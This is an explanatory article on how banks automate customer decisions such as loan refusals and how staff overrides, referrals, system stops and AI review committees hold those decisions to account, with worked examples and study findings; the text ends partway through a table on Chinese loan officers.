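# Human Override and AI Review Committees in Banks: Accountability for Automated Decisions

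## How banks automate decisions and where people step in

Banks use statistical models and fixed rules to make many of their decisions about customers, including who gets a loan or a credit card, which payments go through, which customers a financial-crime team investigates, and whose account the bank closes. An automated decision is a decision about a customer that a system reaches by model or rule, whether or not a person then confirms it. Lenders were adding up points on application forms decades before machine learning was widely discussed. Newer models mostly fit into the same process, in which a system estimates a risk, a rule turns the estimate into an outcome, and people can change the outcome at certain points.

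The points where people step in differ considerably in what they can change. A loan officer can approve one refused applicant, but this does not change the model. If a manager switches the model off, that alone does not help the people the bank has already turned down.

### One loan application, from data to outcome

Anna, an invented applicant, asks a bank to lend her £4,000. The bank has data from her application form, such as her income and how long she has lived at her address, and from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from lenders. Her bureau file shows one credit card and two missed payments last spring, but not that she was in hospital at the time.

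Software then turns the data into a score, a number that expresses the estimated risk that Anna will default. *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, is old but still describes the steps clearly. Modellers take a sample of past accounts and sort them into good and bad. For mainstream borrowers, "bad" normally includes payments 90 days late and debts the bank has written off. A typical sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The modellers look for the characteristics that best separate good accounts from bad and give points to each possible answer, so ten years with one employer might earn more than six months. Anna's points add up to her score. Machine-learning models replace the table of points with something harder to read, often a large collection of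 decision trees, but they still produce a number.

On their own, most scores only rank people by risk. To read a score as a probability, the bank has to calibrate it by checking it against actual defaults. The FDIC gives the example of a credit bureau chart that shows 1 customer in 20 defaulting at a certain score, when the bank using it sees 5 in 20. The score may still rank that bank's customers well, but the bank will underestimate their risk if it relies on the chart.

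The last step is the cut-off, the score at which the bank's rule switches from refusing to accepting. Managers choose it, by weighing the income from extra approvals against the extra losses. Suppose a loan like Anna's earns the bank £400 if she repays and costs it £3,600 if she defaults. With a chance of default *p*, lending pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × 400 > *p* × 3,600,

which works out as *p* < 10%. So the bank puts its cut-off at the score where one applicant in ten defaults. Say that score is 600. Anna gets 584, and a refusal goes out without anyone at the bank having looked at her file.

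### The two errors

A lender can accept a customer who defaults, or refuse one who would have repaid. Any realistic cut-off produces both errors, and raising it reduces the first but increases the second. The second error is much more common near the cut-off than people tend to expect. Applicants who score just under 600 have a chance of default just over 10%, so almost nine in ten of them would have repaid. This happens even when the model works perfectly, because in the example a default costs the lender nine times what a repaid loan earns.

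The bank reliably finds out about only one of these errors, because defaults turn up in its accounts but it never sees how a refused applicant would have paid. If she borrows elsewhere, her bureau file may later give a hint. Modellers fill the gap by making assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed, a method called reject inference. Lending to these applicants would provide real data, but the FDIC regards that as too expensive to do just to improve a model. A bank could therefore mark down people like Anna for years while its loss figures looked excellent.

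### Fraud blocks, money-laundering alerts and account closures

Other automated decisions have the same two errors in some form, but the timing and the feedback are different.

| Decision | Typical speed | Harm from an error | Does the bank learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal or approval | Seconds to days | A sound applicant goes without credit, or the bank loses money on a default | Defaults yes, wrongful refusals rarely |
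| Fraud block on a payment | Often under a second | A genuine payment fails, or a thief gets the money | Usually, and soon: the customer confirms the payment or reports the theft |
| Money-laundering alert | Days to months, with an analyst reading the alert | An innocent customer faces questions and delays, or criminal money moves on | Seldom: authorities rarely report back, and the bank generally may not tell customers it has reported them |
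| Account closure | Usually weeks of notice, though a freeze can be immediate | A customer may lose the means to receive wages and pay rent, or the bank keeps a criminal as a client | Rarely, unless the customer complains |

Card payments happen too quickly for a person to review each one first, so a fraud system has to hold the payment or let it go, and people get involved afterwards. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro-area banks, held workshops with 13 of them. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), their fraud models raise alerts in real time for investigators to follow up. All of the banks using AI to detect fraud kept some human involvement, but that could mean oversight after the event, for instance when a client complained.

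Fraud teams have one advantage over lending teams because they can phone the customer and ask whether a flagged transaction was genuine. A bank can therefore count its false fraud alarms fairly well, but its count of wrongly refused borrowers is always partly guesswork.

### Five points where people enter

Referral, override and customer review each affect one case, while a system stop or committee approval affects every case the system handles.

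Referral means sending a case to a person when the system's own rules don't allow it to decide alone. Some banks set a band of scores around the cut-off and have staff judge every application inside it. Others use two scores, such as one from the application form and one from the bureau, and refer applicants who pass one and fail the other. If Anna's bank refers everyone between 590 and 610, no one reviews her application, because her score of 584 falls outside the band. With a 595, she would have reached an underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications, who could have asked what happened last spring. Because the bank sets the band in advance, applicants the model badly misjudges may score far outside it and never reach a person, even though their cases most need one.

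An override is a decision by an authorised employee that departs from the system's outcome in a single case. If a branch manager who knows about Anna's hospital stay approves her anyway, that is a low-side override, because her score is below the cut-off. Refusing someone who had passed would be a high-side override. The hospital stay is soft information, a fact about a customer that is hard to put into a model, and such information is the best reason for having overrides. The FDIC accepts that overrides bring in information the scoring system lacks, but tells examiners to expect "considerable caution" where the system is predicting losses well, since constant overrides can defeat the purpose of the cut-off. An override also requires someone to notice the case, and nothing in the process sends Anna's file to the manager.

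When a customer asks for a review, a person reconsiders a decision the bank has already made. After her refusal, Anna writes to the bank and encloses a letter from the hospital. A reviewer with the power to reverse the decision can now do what the manager might have done, but only because Anna knew she could ask and thought it worth the trouble. The ECB found that banks understood "human in the loop" differently, and that for some it meant only explaining a credit decision to a customer who asked. That is much weaker than a review, because an employee who explains Anna's missed payments to her might have no power to approve the loan.

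Suppose the reviewer also finds that Anna's card company does not report credit limits to the bureau. Anna owes £1,500 on a card with a £5,000 limit, so she is using 30% of her credit. When the limit is missing, the FDIC explains, a scoring model may substitute the highest balance the customer has had. For Anna that is £2,000, which makes her usage look like 75% and lowers her score. The reviewer can correct this for Anna, but every other applicant with a card from the same company may have the same problem, and most of them will never write in.

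For them the bank needs a system stop, a control that limits, suspends or switches off a whole system. The bank could block automatic refusals for holders of that company's cards and send them all to underwriters, or go back to an older model while someone fixes the data. Either measure protects later applicants but doesn't reopen past refusals, which the bank would have to search for separately. The bank also needs a fallback procedure, and the ECB reported that few of the banks in its workshops had explicit ones for when AI fails.

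Committee approval comes before any of this. An AI review committee is a standing group in a bank that advises on, approves or refuses uses of AI; banks also call it an ethics committee, a council or a governance board. Months before Anna applied, such a committee could have asked what the model does when a credit limit is missing, and refused approval until it had an answer. It could also have demanded a wider referral band. It could not have taken account of her hospital stay, because committees judge systems on test results and documents and don't ordinarily see individual files. Whether a committee would think to ask about missing credit limits depends on its members and procedure.

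### The three lines of defence

Banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, which they call lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk. In lending, this is the department that uses the model and bears the losses, and it includes Anna's underwriter and branch manager. The second line is the risk and compliance staff who challenge the business, for example by testing the model independently. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. AI review committees don't have a fixed place in this scheme. Some banks in the ECB workshops gave staff in the first line, the second line or both the right to approve or veto uses of AI. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article on the same workshops, says that oversight of AI by the second and third lines may need further development.

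### How much banks automate

Nearly every bank now uses AI for something. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use it and the other 8% are testing or discussing it. The latest British survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's news report *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The respondents include insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and the regulators caution that the mix of firms and the scope of the survey changed between editions.

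Far fewer firms let AI act without a person. The regulators asked 105 of the firms detailed questions about AI agents, which are software that can carry out multi-step tasks. Eighty percent had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. About 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

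That last figure covers AI agents, so it doesn't show how many firms automate decisions about customers. The system that refused Anna, for example, used a score and a cut-off, without an agent. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered AI uses of every kind two years earlier, and found some automated decision-making in 55% of them and fully autonomous decision-making in 2%. These percentages count uses of AI, not decisions. A single credit model may decide thousands of applications, while another use drafts memos for one team.

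At the ECB workshops, banks said that AI supports the people who make credit-scoring decisions, except on small retail loans. Decisions on those loans are "sometimes" automated according to one slide and "often" according to another. Both descriptions rest on what a handful of banks reported about themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from them to the whole sector. Still, the reports suggest that customers borrowing small amounts, like Anna, are the least likely to have a person decide their application.

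Bank executives expect much more automation. FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, surveyed 300 of them in 31 countries for a report published in October 2026. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) notes that the work was commissioned by SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that all but one of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, and that 76% expected autonomous decisions of this kind at scale by 2031. About a quarter expected them within two years. Because these are forecasts gathered for companies with an interest in the answer, they are better evidence of what executives intend than of what will happen.

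The same executives gave a less favorable account of their own controls, though it is harder to tell how the sponsors' interests affected these results, since SAS also sells tools for governing AI. Only 18% had AI governance fully in operation, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits. Gibson also reports that 92% knew of at least one large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that staff had developed or were running outside the bank's formal governance, so a review committee may never have had the chance to reject it.

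## Overriding a single decision: types, records and measures

In a low-side override, staff approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off, such as Anna with her 584. In a high-side override, they refuse an applicant who scored above it, perhaps because an underwriter has learned that the applicant is about to lose his job. The first mistake a bank can make with overrides is to count them badly.

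The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, noticed in the 1990s that lenders and their suppliers agreed roughly on the terms but calculated the rates in different ways. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), better known as Bulletin 97-24, it recommended two formulas:

low-side override rate = applicants approved below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

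high-side override rate = applicants refused above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

An override rate depends on which applicants the bank counts in the denominator. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 3,000 of them score below the cut-off, and staff approve 150 of those 3,000. The low-side rate is 5%. If the bank divides the same 150 by all 10,000 applicants, it gets 1.5%, and its staff seem to follow the score much more closely than they do.

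### What counts as an override

Supervisors sort overrides by reason. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) and the OCC's bulletin use nearly the same three categories. An informational override is based on a fact the model didn't have, such as Anna's hospital stay or, in one of the OCC's examples, large deposits at the bank. A policy override applies a special rule management has set for a type of application, such as refusing everyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score. An intuitive override is based on what the OCC called "gut feeling".

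If staff always apply a policy override in the same way, the bank could write it into the system as a rule, and the override would no longer be needed. The bank can't turn an override based on gut feeling into a rule, and a colleague can't check it.

A referral is not an override, because the system has not reached an outcome for the employee to depart from. Referrals are easily confused with recommendations. The OCC's current handbook for examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), describes systems that approve or refuse some applications automatically and send others to staff marked "recommended approve" or "recommended decline". An underwriter who goes against one of those recommendations has made an override.

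Banks can also use referrals to make their override rates look small. Most large retail lenders send borderline scores to underwriters, according to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, another examiners' handbook. In 1997 the OCC objected to banks that left this band of scores out of their override figures, and recommended treating the top of the band as the cut-off. Suppose another 1,000 applicants fall inside a referral band and underwriters approve 500 of them. By the OCC's method the low-side rate is 650 out of 4,000, or about 16%, instead of 5%. That seems to overstate overrides, because the bank asked its underwriters to judge those 1,000 people. But the OCC had good reason to want them counted somewhere, because results in the band show how well the score works for marginal applicants. A bank could report the band on a separate line.

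The FDIC defines exceptions to lending policy as conditions in approved loans that go against the bank's policies or underwriting guidelines. A typical example is a debt-to-income ratio above the permitted maximum. An applicant with a score of 700 may need an exception because she already owes too much, even though nobody has overridden her score. Anna's approval would be an override, and also an exception if the bank's written policy set 600 as the minimum. Since only approved loans can contain exceptions, a bank that tracks only exceptions will miss all high-side overrides, in which staff turn away applicants whose scores qualified them.

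### Who may override, and what the bank records

Banks often limit what each employee may approve by the size and risk of the loan, which the OCC calls laddered authority. At a hypothetical bank, an underwriter might override decisions alone on loans up to £5,000 and a team leader up to £25,000, with a credit committee deciding anything larger. One underwriter could then override the decision on Anna's £4,000 loan. The OCC doesn't recommend any particular arrangement. A single approver is fast and clearly accountable, but can do a lot of damage if careless or dishonest. Committees pool their members' knowledge, but they are slower and can make it less clear who is responsible.

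A second sign-off is a compromise between the two. Under the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) rules on models, it comes from outside the business. Risk managers, who have no sales targets to meet, review overrides by business lines before they take effect. But a second signature adds little if the reviewer reads only the first person's conclusion.

In Anna's case, a useful record would include her score, the cut-off that day, the system's outcome, the size of the loan, the hospital's letter, and the names of the people who proposed and approved the override. It would also include a reason code, which is a label such as "missed payments explained by illness" chosen from a fixed list, so that the bank can group similar cases later. FICO, which develops widely used credit scores, advises lenders in *Model Management Best Practices* to give every override a code and to remove vague codes such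 as "miscellaneous". A busy underwriter will use a catch-all code if there is one, and the bank can learn very little from the overrides recorded under it.

The bank then has to wait to see how the loan performs, and the OCC noted that a new borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. The Central Bank of Bahrain, in its rules on credit ratings, requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately, which works only if the override code stays on the loan. The FDIC tells examiners to check whether the way a bank drops codes from exception loans distorts its tracking, and the same problem arises with overrides. If staff delete the code once a borrower's finances recover, the loans that still carry it will mostly be the bad ones, and overrides will appear to have performed worse than they did.

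### How staff at German lenders use their discretion

Rules like these don't show what staff do in practice. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied German consumer lending up to about €1 million. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, of whom 10 worked for lenders. The other interviewees included debt counsellors and people from the credit bureau Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin.

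The lenders' systems show staff a traffic light. Green means the front desk should generally approve the loan, and red means it should refuse. Yellow means the application is referred to a risk analyst, who reviews it and can decide largely independently of the system. According to the interviewees, these systems follow fixed rules and don't use machine learning, although some staff who work with them called them AI.

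Staff also override clear results, in both directions. One adviser described a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The money easily covered the gap, but the system showed no income, so it would keep recommending refusal until a person intervened. Informational overrides are meant for facts like this. In the adviser's other example, which went against the customer, a business looked sound, but a colleague remembered an earlier default in the same industry and said the bank no longer lent to that industry. One bad loan is very weak evidence about the next firm, though it can be mistaken for the kind of information that justifies an override.

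Staff sometimes bypass the system altogether. One interviewee recalled that when parents on parental leave wanted a home loan, a colleague said to do everything manually. That was probably sensible, but when the system produces no outcome to compare with the decision, the loan may not appear in the override rate.

Front-desk staff have no authority to decide clear cases, apart from individual special solutions, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by HIIG, the Berlin research institute behind the study. Customers who apply online may not reach the front desk at all, and one banker complained that online forms have no free-text field for explaining an unusual situation.

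Züger and colleagues also suggest that analysts may be more cautious if their bonus depends on accurate forecasts rather than lending volume, and that staff who fear serious consequences for one wrong decision may stick to the system's recommendation. The study can't show how common any of this is, because the team didn't count overrides or follow the loans. Its evidence also comes from bank employees who argue that their own judgement is indispensable, and they have an interest in saying so.

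### Do the approvals pay?

A bank can eventually find out whether its low-side overrides were right. For example, a loan larger than Anna's might earn the bank £800 if the customer repays and lose it £5,000 if the customer defaults. The break-even default probability, calculated as for Anna's loan, is 800 ÷ 5,800, or about 13.8%.

In the earlier example, staff approved 150 people below the cut-off. If 18% of them, or 27, default, the bank loses £135,000 on those loans and earns £98,400 from the 123 people who repay. The overrides then lose £36,600 overall, an average of £244 each. With 20 defaults, they would make a profit of £4,000.

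The loss is real, but as evidence of bad judgement it is weaker than it looks. Even if the true risk of these loans had been exactly at the break-even point, the bank would have seen 27 or more defaults about 9% of the time by chance. The total may also hide large differences between reasons. Suppose the codes split the loans like this:

| Reason for approval | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Result |
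|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information, with evidence | 90 | 9 | 10% | £19,800 profit |
| Gut feeling | 60 | 18 | 30% | £56,400 loss |
| Total | 150 | 27 | 18% | £36,600 loss |

A manager who saw only the bottom row might ban all low-side overrides, including the profitable ones. The OCC told banks to phase out overrides they couldn't show to be effective, and that advice makes much more sense when applied to each code separately.

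The break-even rate shows whether overrides make money. To find out whether staff have information the model lacks, the bank has to compare the actual default rate with the rate the model predicted for the same people. If the model had predicted that 25% of these 150 people would default and only 18% did, staff chose better than the score alone would have, but the overrides still lost money.

Compliance Action (1999), a US publication for bank compliance staff, advised lenders to look for low-side overrides among their bad loans. It argued that a disproportionate number was "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". Such a result is some evidence that the system works, but very little evidence that the officer chose badly. According to the score, everyone below the cut-off is a worse risk than the average borrower, so these loans should be overrepresented among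 the defaults even when the officer has chosen well.

### Refusals that leave no repayment record

High-side overrides are much harder to judge, because the bank has no repayment record for anyone it refuses. Suppose staff refuse 210 of the 7,000 applicants who passed the cut-off, a high-side rate of 3%, and the model estimates their average risk of default at 5%. At that risk a loan earns £510 on average, so if the model is right, the refusals cost the bank about £107,000. If staff noticed something the model missed and the true risk was 18%, they saved the bank about £51,000, but the bank's accounts would look the same in both cases.

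This probably also affects how officers behave. If an officer approves a bad risk, the eventual default is linked to that officer, but if the officer refuses a good customer, nothing happens. A financial researcher told Züger and colleagues about a lender that will refuse a loan over an employee's bad gut feeling, even when everything else looks good. This is more common with property loans but also happens with consumer loans. Such a lender may never learn whether those feelings are accurate.

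The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants staff want to refuse. One in five would be 42 loans, and the bank could expect about two defaults if the model is right and seven or eight if the risk is really 18%. The FDIC objected to the cost of lending just to improve a model, but that objection is weaker here because these applicants passed the cut-off. The bank would lose about £10,000 on the sample if staff are right and earn about £21,000 if they are wrong. It would have to leave out suspected fraudsters and people who plainly can't afford the loan, since a default also harms the borrower. It would therefore learn nothing about those refusals.

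Other methods cost less but are less conclusive. Credit bureau records can show how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those loans may have been quite different. A bank that assigns applications to underwriters at random can also compare strict underwriters with lenient ones. For example, one underwriter might refuse 6% of the applicants above the cut-off and another 2%. If the extra refusals are catching bad risks, the lenient underwriter's loans should default more often. If both sets of loans default at the same rate, the strict underwriter is probably turning away good customers. But the two differ on only about four applicants in a hundred, so the bank would need many thousands of applications to detect a difference in default rates.

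Low-side figures have a similar gap. The bank learns how the 150 approvals turned out, but not whether its staff overlooked better candidates among the 2,850 applicants who were still refused.

### Comparing two groups of customers

Profitable overrides can still be unfair. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. The OCC reasoned that when scores alone decide, applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so giving them different answers is not unequal treatment. The score itself may still put one group at a disadvantage, which is a separate problem. Once staff can override, two people with the same score of 584 can get different answers. Wayne Rushton, a senior OCC official, said in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that overriding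 too often "creates a risk that lending criteria will not be uniformly applied".

The obvious check is to compare override rates between groups, but the overall rates can mislead. In this invented example, staff treat both groups identically at every level of score:

| Score | Group A: approved / applicants | Group B: approved / applicants | Rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580–599 | 40 / 400 | 10 / 100 | 10% |
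| Below 580 | 2 / 100 | 8 / 400 | 2% |
| All below the cut-off | 42 / 500 | 18 / 500 | 8.4% for A, 3.6% for B |

Group A's overall rate is more than twice as high only because more of its members scored close to the cut-off, so the bank has to compare people with similar scores. Suppose it finds 400 applicants from each group with scores between 580 and 599, of whom staff approved 40 (10%) in group A and 16 (4%) in group B. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

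Someone then has to read the files. The OCC described how its examiners might compare low-side approvals from one group with refused applicants from the other who had about the same scores, to see whether those refused were just as well qualified. They could run the same check on high-side refusals. If applicants in the first group more often sent letters explaining their missed payments, that might justify each approval taken alone, but examiners would still need to ask whether staff had requested letters from both groups. The OCC treated uneven help from staff as a possible source of discrimination in itself.

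Anna's case has this weakness. Her branch manager could approve her because the manager happened to know about the hospital. Another applicant with the same score and illness who knew nobody at the branch would be refused, and each decision would look reasonable in its own file.

### How many overrides are too many?

US supervisors used to treat frequent overrides mainly as a fault. In 1997 the OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the bad practices its examiners had found and told banks to set maximum override rates. In its 2007 card manual the FDIC called a high volume of overrides "equivalent to having no cut-off score". If staff approve many applicants who score below the cut-off, the bank no longer knows what losses to expect and has trouble working out later whether the model or the staff caused them.

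Neither agency set a general limit. Compliance Action reported "word on the street" that OCC examiners scrutinized lenders more closely when overrides exceeded 10%, but warned that this threshold was unwritten. It suggested that banks begin their own audit at 5% or less, a level that the bank with 150 low-side approvals had reached.

Neither supervisor wanted banks to eliminate overrides. Both accepted that overrides might rise for a while when a bank moved to a new system, and the FDIC warned that having no policy exceptions could mean the policy was too vague to limit anything. The OCC repeats that warning in its 2026 handbook and tells examiners not to criticise a loan solely because it has an exception. US regulators rescinded the 1997 bulletin in April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

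Züger and colleagues interpret a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice to mean that a decision can still count as automated when a person is involved, if that person relies strongly on the system's output. They also recommend that staff be able to make exceptions when a customer's situation doesn't fit the system.

These views mostly don't conflict. The American supervisors worried about how often staff overrode decisions and whether they did so consistently, whereas the European concern is whether staff can override at all. A bank that gives its underwriters full authority could still have an override rate of 1%, either because its model is good or because the underwriters have stopped reading the files, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

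The conflict arises when a bank treats its maximum override rate as a quota. Suppose the limit is 5% a month, staff reach it on the 20th, and Anna applies on the 21st with her letter from the hospital. The underwriter has no real power to change the outcome and must refuse her for a reason unrelated to her. Banks have good reason to worry about unjustified overrides. Sales staff have reasons to argue weak loans past a cut-off, and CBUAE, for example, forbids banks to ignore an approved model's outputs when the results are commercially disappointing. Requiring documented reasons and an independent sign-off addresses that risk more directly than a quota does.

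A limit on overrides works better as a signal to investigate. The OCC partly intended it that way, since it wanted banks to monitor override levels to see whether their models were missing something important. If forty overrides in a year cite parental leave, the bank can correct the model or refer every applicant on parental leave to an underwriter. Its override rate will then fall, and these applicants will get the same consideration whether or not they find a sympathetic employee.

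## Do human overrides make decisions more accurate or fairer?

Overrides make a bank's decisions more accurate only if staff correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right, accepting people who would repay and refusing people who would not. An underwriter then reviews every file, corrects 40 of the 100 mistakes, and overturns 45 of the 900 correct decisions. The bank now has 105 mistakes instead of 100, even though the underwriter left 95% of the system's correct decisions unchanged.

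More generally, let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that staff correct, and *s* the share of correct decisions that they spoil. Overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

If the system errs in 10% of cases, overrides improve accuracy only when staff are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. If it errs in 5%, they must be more than nineteen times as likely. A lender would also weight the mistakes by cost, which this formula leaves out, but staff would still have to be more selective as the system improves.

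Staff can rely on a machine's output too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept the output without enough checking, keeps *c* low. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to give the output less weight than its accuracy deserves, raises *s*. A bank can't detect either problem from the override rate, because an underwriter who overturns 100 decisions in 1,000 may have corrected every mistake or made 100 new ones.

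### Software against underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes a large lending experiment that had no overrides but is a useful baseline. In 2013 a non-bank US car-finance company introduced software that could do an underwriter's whole job. It kept its underwriters and randomly assigned each application to the software or to a person. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 car dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

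The underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit on the money the company put in. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative gain of 10.2%. Their default rate was also 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Almost a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted, so the company was serving much riskier borrowers than a mainstream bank would.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* found that underwriters and software performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters fell behind, while the software's results stayed fairly stable. These findings count against a common argument for keeping underwriters, which is that they can handle complicated cases.

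Some of the gap probably came from how the company paid its underwriters. They earned commission, and several lenders bid for each loan, with the car dealer picking the best offer. The underwriters charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points lower than the software did, which helps to win loans but earns less on each. For high-risk borrowers, the company also restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and the underwriters' loans bunched just below that limit. In this group, the software's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years. The bunching looks more like underwriters fitting risky loans to the rule than trouble with complex files, which wouldn't make loans pile up under a threshold.

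A lender could use this comparison to estimate what might happen if it replaced its underwriters, but not to learn much about overrides. The underwriters never saw the software's recommendations, so they couldn't correct them. A person who is less accurate than the software can still improve its decisions. Someone who would misjudge 200 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example when working alone could reduce the software's mistakes by fixing five obvious ones and leaving its other decisions unchanged.

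### Giving people a say over the score

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to an override. Their 428 lenders were trade creditors (suppliers that let business customers pay later), not banks. All subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that scores customers with a neural network and recommends a credit line for each. The researchers randomly gave half the lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended line and told them to use their expertise and private information.

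Lenders who had the slider increased their departures from the recommended credit lines by 18% more than lenders without it. On average, their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores also improved more. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. Lenders with the slider did no better than those without it on listed companies or on private firms that used social media.

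Where lenders faced strong competition for a customer, the ones with the slider ended up with worse credit risks but also won more orders from these customers. The neural network predicts late payment, whereas a supplier also cares about sales, so accepting a worse risk may have been a reasonable commercial choice even if it looks like a mistake by the model's standard. A bank would face the same ambiguity if a branch manager approved a doubtful loan to keep a good business client.

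Costello and colleagues compared more discretion with less, because lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation to some extent. The experiment was short, and Costello disclosed that she sat on the platform's advisory board.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, looked more directly at how people pick the right cases to change, which the slider experiment doesn't explain. In their field experiment, evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. Decisions by people and the algorithm together were better than those by either alone, although the size of the gain differed across the four conditions.

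In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the algorithm was already very accurate, so evaluators were usually right to follow it, and the gains came from the few cases where they corrected it. Evaluators who could see its reasons chose better when to disagree, though they did not disagree much more often. In the formula's terms, *c* rose relative to *s*. Lenders refused fewer sound applicants without approving many more bad ones.

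Evaluators benefited most from what the researchers call self-contradiction, where the factors that the algorithm highlights don't fit together. A mismatch between the reasons and the file can help in the same way. In Anna's case, the missing credit limit made her card usage look like 75%. An underwriter who sees only a score of 584 has no reason to suspect an error. But if the screen lists "uses 75% of available credit" as a main reason for refusal, the underwriter can check her card statement and find the true figure is 30%.

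Wang and colleagues also found that general differences between how people and the algorithm reached decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. So a bank probably gains little by hiring underwriters who simply think differently from its model, or by telling staff to be more sceptical. Reviewers need a specific sign that the model has gone wrong in the case they are reviewing.

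### What loan officers added at a Chinese lender

The most detailed evidence comes from a licensed non-bank lender to small businesses in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought people back because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risks by charging more, and because it wanted to reach more clients whose prospects were hard to judge from data.

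*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to a loan officer at random. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons.

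The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. This figure is a share of approved loans rather than a low-side override rate, because the company could not keep records of applicants it turned away. It is still unusually high, since it means that officers approved most of these loans by overriding the AI.

Officers also changed the loan terms. On average, they approved 161,846 yuan of credit instead of the 126,947 the AI had suggested, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay.

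#### Did the officers help on average?

The company knows what these loans earned, but Chen and colleagues have to estimate what it would have earned by following the AI. They estimate that officers raised profit by an average of 0.2% of the amount lent. Officers raised profit on an estimated 57% of the loans, according to the researchers' May 2026 slides, and lowered it on about 43%.

The researchers assume that if the company had refused the applicants the AI would have refused, it would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. This assumption lowers the AI's average interest rate from 18.2% to 16.4%, which also lowers the profit that officers have to beat. The officers' average gain is so small that a different assumption could turn it into a loss.

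The assumption is reasonable, since a lender earns no interest from people it refuses. But the researchers apply it to only part of the money. The AI would also have lent each borrower less, and they leave out the profit from lending the difference to other customers. By their figures, officers made an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan and the AI would have made 12,109. Dividing these by the average credit limits gives about 8.1% for the officers and 9.5% for the AI. The officers seem to have earned more per loan because they lent more, though they made less profit on each yuan. If the company had other good borrowers waiting, following the AI might have been the better choice.

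The researchers also assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under the AI's terms. They get similar results when they drop loans that defaulted. However, very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and the company may press a debtor's relatives and business associates for payment. The study therefore can't show whether officers recognise people who will default, which is the skill most banks want from them.

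It isn't clear from this evidence whether officers helped on average. Chen and colleagues put more weight on their comparisons of which loans officers improved and which they made worse. These are more reliable because an error in estimating the AI's profit should affect loans with and without a given feature in much the same way.

#### Which loans the officers improved

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution, in yuan per 100 lent |
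|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
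| Employee who took the application works in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
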